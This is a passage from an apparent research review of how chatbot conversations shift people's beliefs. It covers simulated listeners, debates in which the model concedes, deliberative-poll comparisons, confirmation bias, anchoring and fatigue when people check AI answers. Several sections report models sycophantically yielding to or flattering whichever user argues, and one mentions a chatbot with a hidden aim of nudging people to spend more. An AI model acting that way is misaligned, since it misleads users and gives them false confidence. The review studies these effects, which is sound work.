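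This was also roughly the average. Biswas and colleagues estimated that ratings moved 0.494 points for each point the benchmark moved. Among ratings that moved at all, the slope was 0.949. But a rating's movement is part of the outcome, so selecting the ratings that moved changes the slope even if everyone learns in the same way. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that people either ignore feedback or respond to it almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

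For example, suppose the benchmark falls by 10 points and everyone's private belief falls by 5. If people answer only in multiples of ten, about half will report a drop of 10 and the rest will report no change. The slope will be 0.5 across all ratings and 1.0 among those that moved, even though everyone's belief moved half as far as the benchmark. The same ratings could arise if half the people followed the benchmark exactly and the other half ignored the feedback. The slope among ratings that moved can't distinguish these cases, so it describes only the reports and doesn't measure how people learn.

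Some people seem to have missed something they could have learned. People who never changed their rating in 30 questions received feedback that differed from their beliefs about as much as it did for everyone else. By the end of a task, their ratings were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for people who changed theirs at least once. People who never changed their rating in one task were also more likely to keep it unchanged in the others, although many did so in only one task. This suggests that keeping the same rating is partly a stable habit and partly a response to the situation.

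People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. The Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation* discusses work by Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg on people who revise an estimate in steps instead of continuously. Forsgren and colleagues link accurate stepwise revision to what people already know about the task and how they give their answers.

The 44-point average in PersuasionTrace has the same weakness as the slope among ratings that moved. K-means grouped people largely by how far they moved, so the average for the group that moved furthest was bound to be large. It doesn't estimate how far a persuadable person would move in another conversation. The average for all 84 people was about 23 points, which also includes any regression toward the mean.

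### Building a simulated listener

Conversations with real people are expensive, so many researchers test persuasive chatbots on language models that play the listener. Moore and colleagues built a more structured simulation and compared it with their human participants. The simulation stores the listener's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements joined by arrows that show how belief in one statement affects the probability of another. For the claim about social media, one statement is that constant use of algorithmic feeds reduces people's attention span for critical thinking. One language model proposed the statements and arrows, and another supplied the probabilities by predicting how a randomly selected American adult would answer.

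When a message arrives, a language model splits it into up to five arguments. It scores each argument's direction (p) from 0, for one that works against the persuader's goal, to 1, for one that fully supports it. It also scores the argument's relevance to each statement in the network (r) and how much the argument relies on reasoning, emotion and credibility. The argument's strength (φ) depends on its reasoning, emotion and credibility scores and on what kind of appeal the simulated listener is susceptible to.

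The program then updates the network. For an argument that supports the persuader's goal, it calculates:

f = (φ ÷ 3) × r

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

likelihood ratio = 1 + f × u

Suppose a persuader arguing for the main claim makes an argument with a strength of 1, a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of 0.9. Then f is 0.3 and u is 0.8, so the odds that the statement is true rise by a factor of 1.24. A statement that started at 50% goes to about 55%. Belief in the main claim rises less, from 50% to just under 52%, if the claim has a 66% chance of being true when the statement is true and a 34% chance when it is false.

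Finally, a language model writes the listener's reply based on the conversation, the updated beliefs and the arguments from the last message. For example, a listener who is susceptible to emotion might worry about who will get hurt, while one who cares more about logic might ask for evidence.

These rules make it hard for the simulated listener to reproduce the drift back in the human trajectories. An argument for the persuader's side pushes beliefs in the persuader's direction. A real person may remember an objection while writing her reply and return part of the way to her original view, but the simulated listener's own replies don't change the network.

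Even so, the network-based listener scored well on human-likeness. GPT-5.4 read conversations along with the ratings given during them and scored how human the listener seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The network-based listener averaged 81.3 and real people averaged 80.0, a difference small enough to be chance. A language model told only to reply and report its belief averaged 64.7. A model that was also given a description of the network, but not the rules for updating it, did no better, averaging 64.2.

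No people did the judging, so these scores show what GPT-5.4 judges to be human. GPT-5.4 reportedly scored 50 human conversations from the standard group, but the paper's appendix lists only 32 people in that group, with one conversation each. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but some conversations must have been counted more than once or come from another group.

A second test compared the simulations' final beliefs and belief changes with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was nearly the same for all three listeners, at 0.143 for the network-based one and 0.145 for each of the other two. Using one real person to predict another gave a slightly larger error, 0.151.

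A simulation can have a smaller average error than real people do when used to predict each other, and still not behave like any actual person. Suppose one man's belief doesn't move and another's moves 40 points. Using either man to predict the other gives an error of 40 points. Predicting 20 points for both gives an error of 20, although neither man's belief moved by 20.

### Simulated users in place of people

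The choice of simulated listener can reverse a study's result. Moore and colleagues compared five leading language models with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. This persuader ranked second of six with the plainly prompted listener, first with the listener given a description of the network, and last with the full network. A researcher who used only the plainly prompted listener might conclude that repeating one sentence works better than the arguments of most leading models.

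One especially strange failure of the plain listener involved the proposition that governments should have the right to censor the internet. Its agreement started at about 3%, and GPT-5's arguments barely changed it. When the simple persuader repeated that the proposition was false, agreement jumped to 92%.

The full network resists repetition partly because its update rules give little strength to a bare assertion, which contains little reasoning, emotion or credibility. That seems reasonable, but it remains an assumption until it is tested on people.

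In the study of ChangeMyView, Chen, Chen and Li asked eight language models to play the person who had posted an opinion and judge whether a reply had changed that person's view. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They gave more weight than people did to appeals to credibility and less to purely emotional ones, so they would be poor at checking the finding about ethos. The models also agreed with each other considerably more than with people, which calls for caution when one model judges how human another seems.

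When the researchers asked the eight models to predict a person's reaction instead of playing that person, all of them became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from mostly accepting arguments that had not persuaded people to mostly rejecting arguments that had.

Simulated listeners also differ from people in how often they change their opinions and by how much. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 UK adults for their opinions on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated each person, using that person's starting opinion, background and personality. People often kept their original opinion, while the models changed theirs more often but by smaller amounts. Five of the six models still got the average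 final opinion about right, so comparing averages alone can miss this difference.

The models needed the participants' real starting opinions to do even this well. When they had to estimate those opinions from people's backgrounds and personalities, all six failed to predict the final opinions. In a simulated conversation with many turns, every turn after the first starts from an opinion the model produced rather than a real one, so errors may build up. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift, though they tested only a single round of updating.

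Language models don't estimate a person's change of belief very accurately from a real conversation either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging the person to spend more. Four language models read each conversation and the person's starting belief rating, then predicted the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

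GPT-4o's predicted changes were too small on average, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B were too large. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, but its typical error was still about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Researchers who try to infer influence from saved chats face the same difficulty, and they usually don't even have a starting rating.

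## Discussions in which the model moves more than the person

The 40 people in PersuasionTrace whose ratings changed most were talking with a model that was instructed to keep arguing for one side. Everyday chatbots usually have no such instructions, so when they disagree with someone, they may adopt that person's view. Jiang and colleagues set up debates in which either side could change position, and recorded both final positions.

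The researchers recruited 266 US adults and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Everyone rated their agreement with a statement and explained their view. The control group then read a short case against that view and spent at least ten minutes thinking about it. A second group debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. A third group debated a personalised version, which had a summary of the person's background and attitudes as well as their starting opinion and reasons. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement again.

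The model always started at one end of the scale, strongly agreeing if the person disagreed and strongly disagreeing if the person agreed. Its instructions allowed it to change its stance if the person made compelling points. At the end, the researchers also had the model rate its own agreement. The person and the model both used a nine-point scale, which the researchers reduced to five points for the analysis.

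| Group | People | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement (control) | 83 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

(The paper gives the total as 259, but the three groups add up to 249.)

The average gap between the person and the standard chatbot halved, from 3.46 points to 1.71. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap narrowed mainly because the model moved. In 43, the person moved further than the model, so some people changed their minds even though people's average change was barely larger than in the control group.

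### How firmly people held their ground

People's ratings changed 0.12 points more with the standard chatbot than in the control group, and 0.18 points more with the personalised one. Either difference could easily be due to chance. But this is only weak evidence that the chatbots failed to persuade anyone, partly because the control group also read an argument against their view. In the Levers study, a written argument had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

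The measure also ignores direction. Jiang and colleagues averaged the size of each person's change, so someone who moved one point toward the chatbot counted the same as someone who moved one point away. This can hide persuasion completely. Suppose that, without persuasion, half the people would go up by one point and half would go down by one, so the average size of the change would be 1. If a chatbot pushes everyone up by half a point, half the people go up by 1.5 and half go down by 0.5, and the average size is still 1.

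The study was also small. For the standard chatbot, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.22 to 0.46. The average effect in the Levers study, 9.4 points out of 100, would be about 0.38 on a five-point scale, which falls within that interval.

The model's movement is clearer, since its rating didn't change in the control group, where there was no debate. But it started at the end of the scale, so it could only move toward the middle, and its instructions invited it to. Its rating also didn't always match what it wrote. Two people and GPT-4.1 judged the stance of 50 of its closing arguments, and the majority's rating matched the model's own in 66% of cases. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), a study of models talking with each other, also found that a model's explicit rating and the stance it takes in a dialogue are distinct. A model may accept a particular argument without changing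 its overall rating as much.

### Personal details and personal stories

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation made both people and the model shift more. People shifted only 0.06 points more, far too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. The model shifted 0.29 points more, with a standard error of about 0.17, so that difference could also be due to chance. Six people swapped sides with the personalised chatbot, compared with one who did so with the standard chatbot.

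In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation made models more emotionally validating and more deferential, but its effect on whether they held a position through ten rounds of rebuttal depended on the role they were playing.

People's own stories may also shift the model's position. In the debate about community service, one participant wrote that they had started volunteering only to meet a graduation requirement but had come to love it. The model replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion, and moved toward the participant's side.

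The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the persuasive strategies in each message and whether the other side's stance then changed. The model's stance changed about equally often after messages with a personal story (40%), an emotional appeal (40%) or a logical argument (41%), although the researchers describe personal stories as among the most likely triggers. The strategy labels were also unreliable for people's messages. A reviewer who checked 50 of these messages accepted 31 labels and rejected 30.

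The model also used stories, often building on something the person had told it. People rated half of these messages persuasive, the highest share for any strategy. But a message can seem persuasive because it agrees with the reader. One participant rated one of these story-based replies persuasive and then restated the original view more firmly.

### Do both sides settle down?

The ratings in this experiment come from before and after the debate, so they don't measure how stances changed during it. GPT-4.1 compared each message from a person with that person's next message and labelled the stance as moving toward the statement, moving away from it or staying the same. It did the same for the model's replies. Reviewers who checked 25 conversations agreed with about 90% of the labels.

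As the debates went on, the share of messages showing a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the model. Jiang and colleagues infer that people are more flexible early on, even if they end up back where they started, and that both sides mostly stay fixed from turn 21 onward.

The paper doesn't report how many debates lasted that long, but there can't have been many. The 25 conversations in the check contained 216 model replies, about nine each. Participants had to send at least five messages, so at most five of those conversations could have reached turn 21, and only if nearly all the others stopped close to the minimum. With so few conversations, one change of stance could greatly alter the percentage for a late turn.

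As in the Levers study, people who continue the debate may also differ from those who stop. If open-minded people change their view early and then leave, the share of messages showing a change will fall even if nobody becomes less flexible. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people throughout, for instance by comparing early and late turns only in debates of at least 20 turns.

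### Models that side with whoever is arguing

Models other than GPT-4o also give way. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, on topics ranging from the death penalty to vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided, and who either pressed the model for an opinion or argued without asking for one.

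A judging model classified every reply in a sample of 289 conversations as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to answer. The verdict stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of the conversations. The rest include cases where the model in the conversation did not yield to the user, such as when it started neutral and then answered an undecided user's question. Some changes may be errors by the judging model, which gave a different verdict in 8% of cases when the researchers reworded its instructions.

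Conversations in which the user took a side give a better measure of how often the model yields. In 44.0% of these, the model didn't share the user's position at the first turn but did at the last. When users stated their view and asked for the model's opinion, the share of replies on their side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the fifth. When users simply argued, the share started at 41% and rose to 78%.

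Nogueira and colleagues also found that when different users argued opposite sides of the same topic, the typical model sided with both on 79% of topics. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 95%, Kimi K2 on 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), where models debated each other, those from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba tended to drift toward neutral, while Grok kept a strong stance. Some models therefore give way much more than others, and Jiang and colleagues might have found much less of this with a different model.

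The simulated users had instructions to argue harder on each of five turns. Real people may give up, change the subject or be persuaded themselves, so these rates measure how models respond to persistent pressure. They don't measure how often models give way in ordinary chats or whether people's views move.

### Flattery without giving way

A model can also flatter a person while still arguing against her. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants rated their view from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after. Some talked with a model told to maintain one of the two positions, if it was tenable, and others with a model given no position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead.

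The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model argued for that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it argued for that instead. Even the model with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

The researchers then had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each conversation was sycophantic. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model in it reinforced the person's opinion without really challenging it, either by agreeing or by softening its disagreement until little of it remained. By this standard, 98% of conversations with no assigned position and about 87% of those with one were sycophantic.

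Sycophancy had no clear relationship with how far people moved (estimated difference −0.05 points, standard error 0.25). But after sycophantic conversations, people felt that the model's views were closer to their own, enjoyed the conversation more and rated the model as more persuasive. Feeling persuaded and changing one's opinion seem to have different causes. People also rated the model about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although it moved them much further toward "not far enough".

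The result on opinion change is less certain than it looks. Sycophancy was so common that only about 40 of the 452 conversations could serve as a comparison, so the data are compatible with a difference of up to about half a point in either direction. Sycophancy might also push people on opposite sides further apart, which would leave the average unchanged. Frantzi and colleagues found no clear sign that its effect depended on people's starting opinions. Since they didn't control how sycophantic each conversation was, even a clear relationship might have had another cause.

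In this study, people changed their views when the model held its position, while in Jiang and colleagues' debates the model shifted and people on average barely did. Perhaps a model is less persuasive when it concedes. But the studies also differ in topic, medium and measurement, so a proper test would randomly assign the same model either to hold its position or to concede.

### Comparing chats with citizens' deliberation

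Political questions often have no correct answer against which to judge a change of view, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the change with those that occur in a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again.

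The researchers took 65 policy questions, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots, from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 US adults, each of whom had one conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed some of the policy questions, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

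Individual ratings moved up or down by an average of about one point on a 0–10 scale. Support tended to rise more after the chats on questions where it also rose more in the deliberative polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so it probably came from discussing the policies rather than from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, though people enjoyed some more than others.

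The polls brought people closer together, but the chats did not. The standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, though the difference from the travel group could be chance (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats.

Two kinds of discussion can shift the average opinion by the same amount but have opposite effects on disagreement. Suppose one person rates a tax at 3 and another rates it at 7. A deliberative poll might move them to 5 and 7, while chats with a model might move them to 3 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way, but the gap between the two people shrinks from 4 points to 2 after the poll and grows to 6 after the chats.

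Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the lack of convergence, because people with opposing views challenge each other more than a chatbot challenges them. They didn't test this, and the sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did bring people with opposite leanings closer together.

This yardstick is appealing because people who disagree about a tax may still agree that hearing both sides and questioning experts is a fair way to form an opinion about it. If a model moved people in a very different direction from the polls, that would be a reason to look for bias. But a match doesn't show that the new views are right or that people adopted them for good reasons, since a chatbot could produce the same average shift with false claims. A mismatch doesn't show that the model did harm, either, since it may have had better or newer information than the briefing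 materials. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

### Why agreement could raise confidence

Suppose a man rates his support for a new tram line at 80 out of 100, then discusses it with a chatbot. The chatbot starts out opposed but accepts his points about traffic and pollution one by one. The conversation gives him no reason to change his rating, but he may become more confident in his arguments because they seem to have survived a challenge.

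Whether he should be more confident depends on what the chatbot would have told an opponent of the tram. If it would have given way to her too, its agreement with him is no evidence that he is right. If he treats that agreement as evidence anyway, he may end up with the false certainty that Batista and Griffiths warn about.

People may allow for some of the model's shift toward their views. Jiang and colleagues' participants rated both chatbots at about 4.5 on a nine-point scale of sycophancy and noticed that the model's position had moved closer to theirs. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and discount it, and that it misleads them mainly when a chatbot is more agreeable than they are used to.

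Few of these studies can show whether confidence rose. Hewitt and colleagues asked people how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the chatbot was, but not how sure they were of their views. Frantzi and colleagues report no results on confidence either, and Nogueira and colleagues had no human participants.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, though, standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments.

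Conlon and Schwardmann found that people became more confident in particular decisions after consulting the ordinary chatbot. Some of the added confidence may have been justified, since accuracy also rose on tasks with a correct answer. But their chatbot didn't start out opposed to the user, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model argues and then gives way. Jiang and colleagues asked people how confident they were before and after the debate, which could help answer that question, but their paper doesn't report those results.

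## People checking an AI's answers: anchoring, confirmation and fatigue

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether people who become more confident after using a chatbot have good reason to be. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments using such questions. To test how well people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do, they chose subjects that few participants would know much about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

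### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. For each question, they estimated the probability that each option was correct, talked with GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model), and then estimated the probabilities again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand and gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly.

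People's own guesses were right 55% of the time. After the conversation they were right 71% of the time, but the model alone had scored 75%. People got 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers right, but the overall score implies that they also got roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had got right, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Only some of the 72 successes came from good questioning. In 20, the model simply gave the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, or worked out the answer by approaching the question in several ways.

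Recchia and colleagues measured the movement in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On average, the probability people gave to the model's earlier answer rose by 1.51 in log-odds when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% (log-odds of 0) would go to 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still moved toward the wrong ones.

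### Reading arguments for both answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Earlier research found that people can reduce it by considering the opposite conclusion. Recchia and colleagues tried this by having half the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before talking with it.

These participants moved toward the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. Starting from 50%, they would end at 74% and the others at 83%. They were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

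People who read the arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for people who hadn't, and the researchers found no significant benefit. If the whole difference came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions would have been about 16 percentage points higher. A remedy that helps only when the AI is wrong will have little effect on average accuracy if the AI is usually right.

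The remedy also made people's probability estimates less accurate. Those who read both arguments had a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who hadn't (lower is better). People who hadn't read both tended to defer to the model with more confidence, which improved their score because the model was right three times out of four. With a less reliable model, the same confidence could have made their score worse.

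It is also unclear why the arguments worked. They may have led people to weigh the evidence more evenly, or people may have trusted the model less after seeing that it could produce arguments for either side.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Participants in the second experiment had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. This time they did not converse with the model. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a third. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

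Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. The questions didn't improve participants' accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert find the correct answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for nearly every correct answer. The researchers graph the increase but don't state its size. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if its conclusion didn't follow.

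A careful person can also find misleading evidence and become surer of a wrong answer, but on average, checking should make them less sure of it. Suppose a woman is 75% confident in an AI's answer, and a web search points to the correct answer two times out of three. Her confidence should rise to 86% if the search supports the AI and fall to 60% if it contradicts the AI. When the AI is wrong, two-thirds of searches will contradict it, so her confidence should average 69% after one search. But if she accepts supporting results and ignores the others, it will average 79%, higher than before she searched.

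The increase in the experiment is therefore consistent with confirmation bias. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and it may have been wrong on some of them because the information online is confusing. On those questions, people might have become surer of the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's answer.

Ten other people researched the questions without any AI and were right 73% of the time. If reading GPT-4's answers had seriously distorted people's research, these ten might have done better than the rest. But the answers also contained useful information, which could have offset any harm. The ten people's scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so their average is only a rough estimate.

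### How the first answer steers the checking

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people's estimates shifted toward the number they saw. A chatbot's first answer can also affect a person's judgment indirectly, by influencing what she asks next and how she reads other sources.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which non-primate was first shown to recognise itself in a mirror, and it answers the Asian elephant. She searches for elephants and mirrors and finds many accurate articles about a 2006 study, which seem to confirm the answer. But bottlenose dolphins had passed a mirror test in 2001, which she might have found if she had searched for her original question instead.

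Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people this question and five others. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and the researchers chose at random which half of the questions got a wrong one. The chatbot's mistakes therefore weren't concentrated on the hardest questions, as they were in the Recchia experiments. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

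The odds that a person would answer correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot's first answer was right. The number of ordinary web pages people visited was not clearly related to their accuracy. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to people staying anchored to the chatbot's answer as they checked it, so that one source that agreed was enough to satisfy them.

The experiment didn't test this explanation, though it is plausible. Everyone saw the chatbot's answer first, so there was no comparison group. A correct answer would also raise accuracy without anchoring, because it is useful information. For the wrong answers, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results, so even an impartial search would often have seemed to support the chatbot. Some participants also reported trusting search results over the chatbot when several results agreed.

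People differed greatly in how much they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. Any difference in accuracy between people who check a lot and people who don't may therefore be partly due to other differences between them, such as how much they already trusted chatbots.

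### Letting the person answer first

Researchers can test for anchoring by varying whether the person or the AI answers first. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with 650 people and questions on mathematics, physics and morality. Some people tried each question themselves before talking with a chatbot, while others used the chatbot from the start. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

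On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than those with Llama. Among people who answered first, the gap was 5 points. Answering first may therefore make people depend less on the model, which helps when the model is weak but loses some of the benefit when it is strong. The evidence is thin because each combination of model and order had only about 1,500 answers, so the 4-point difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

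A trial with doctors found no clear harm from seeing the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. The doctors scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first (95% interval for the difference −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first. The AI alone scored 87%, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped.

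In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their own diagnoses into the chat, and the AI seems to have anchored on them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, 48% of the time when the doctor went first but only 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who writes down her diagnosis to avoid being influenced may therefore get it back as a second opinion. She could get a more independent opinion by writing her diagnosis down outside the chat.

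### Do extra turns lead to wrong answers?

If people tend to confirm what a chatbot has told them, a longer conversation might do more harm than a short one. Recchia and colleagues examined this by comparing the number of turns people took before right and wrong answers, both in data that Bowman and colleagues collected in 2022 and in a replication. In the original study, people used a chatbot to answer factual questions and questions about a long passage of text, and they outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone.

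| Type of question | Data | Average turns before a right answer | Average turns before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| Factual | Replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| Reading | Original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Reading | Replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On the factual questions, each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. For a person with an 80% chance of being right after one turn, this would imply a chance of about 75% after five turns at the original rate, or 68% at the replication's. People who took more than one turn were also right less often than those who took one or none. On the reading questions, the number of turns had no significant relationship with accuracy.

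But people chose how long to talk, as they did in the persuasion experiments, and they may have talked longer about harder questions. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) supports this explanation. It includes an experiment that recorded people's answers before they discussed anything with a model. These first answers were right 53.7% of the time on questions people went on to discuss, compared with 76.7% on questions where they only saw the model's answer. The model was also less accurate on the discussed questions, at 75.3% compared with 90.1%. Longer conversations could therefore be associated with more wrong answers even if the conversations did no harm.

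Harder questions don't always lead to longer conversations. In pilot studies for ChatBench, college mathematics was so hard for most people that they tended to accept the model's first answer with little discussion. People may talk longest when they find a question difficult but still feel able to judge the answer.

Recchia and colleagues offer a related explanation for Bowman and colleagues' results. People may have turned to the chatbot on factual questions only when they didn't know the answer, so a short conversation would be a sign that they did. This could also explain why the reading questions showed no such pattern, since people were unlikely to already know the answer to a question about an unfamiliar text. In the first Recchia experiment, where few people knew the subjects, short conversations didn't go with better answers either.

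Yazan and colleagues found a small relationship in the opposite direction: people were slightly more likely to answer correctly when they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. The analysis compared each person with herself and allowed for differences between questions, which partly addresses the problem of difficulty. But people chose when to send more messages, so this doesn't show that extra turns helped. Together, these findings give little reason to think that extra turns by themselves make people less accurate.

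### Fatigue could raise or lower acceptance

Decision fatigue could lead people to accept a chatbot's answers without checking them, but it could also lead them to stop reading its replies properly and keep the answers they already had. Similarly, when hospital software produces a large number of alerts, doctors start to ignore them, including some that matter.

Whether people accept a chatbot's answer or stick with their own may depend on which takes less effort. The easiest thing is to accept the chatbot's answer if they have none of their own, or to leave theirs unchanged if they have already written one down.

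An experiment on financial advice fits the second case. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Each time, people made a choice, read any advice the AI gave, and then saw their first choice already filled in, so they could keep it without doing anything. The AI advised some participants on every decision and withheld advice from the others on two of the eight. All the advice it gave was sound.

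The researchers separately analyzed decisions in which people who rated their own financial skills highly had made a poor first choice. Among those who received advice every time, acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later, although the decline was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). Among those whose AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%. So the people who received constant advice seem to have become more likely to reject advice that would have helped them.

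Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgment. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.14 rather than 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, while the two groups of experts differed by 15.1 points on the last two decisions, so most of the difference must have another explanation. People also rated their effort only at the end, so the ratings can't show whether it rose before acceptance fell.

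Among everyone else, withholding advice did not reduce the reported effort, and acceptance on the last two decisions was slightly lower, at 68.1% compared with 73.4%. Even if constant advice tires people, the effect on their willingness to follow it may vary from person to person. The experiment lasted only about 15 minutes and involved separate pieces of advice, so it is weak evidence about an hour-long conversation on one subject.

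Yazan and colleagues studied a setting closer to a chat. People were less likely to message the chatbot on later questions, which the researchers attributed to survey fatigue. But people didn't become clearly more likely to agree with the chatbot on later questions, and they didn't become less likely to visit other websites. They may have messaged the chatbot less because they were tired, or because they had decided that asking it wasn't worth the trouble.

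People complain that long conversations tire them. In *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), 12 people who used chatbots at least five days a week described having to retype the same instructions, reread long replies to find the useful line, and ask follow-up questions because they couldn't decide between options. These reports suggest that a chat can be tiring in several ways, but the survey didn't measure whether tiredness changed anyone's judgment.

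All this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies deliberately tired people out before or during a chat and then measured how readily they accepted the chatbot's answers. Comparing early and late turns isn't enough to isolate the effect of fatigue, because by the late turns a person has also read more arguments. A better experiment would give some people a demanding task and others a rest, then have both groups go through the same conversation with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Researchers could measure how often each group checked the chatbot's claims, and how often they accepted its right and wrong answers.

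## Repeated conversations over weeks and months

Experiments on persuasion usually end after one conversation, but people keep going back to chatbots. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults report using AI every day. Over months of use, small shifts in opinion might add up to a large one. But most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades within a month, so the shifts might instead fade between conversations.

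How far repeated conversations move a person's opinion depends on how often they shift it and how quickly each shift fades. Suppose that each time a chatbot argues for a policy, a woman's support for it rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that half of any gain fades every week. If the chatbot argues for the policy once a week, her total gain reaches 15 points after the second conversation and 17.5 after the third, but never exceeds 20. If it does so every three weeks, only about one point of the first gain remains by the second conversation, and her total gain never reaches 12.

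### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues discreetly

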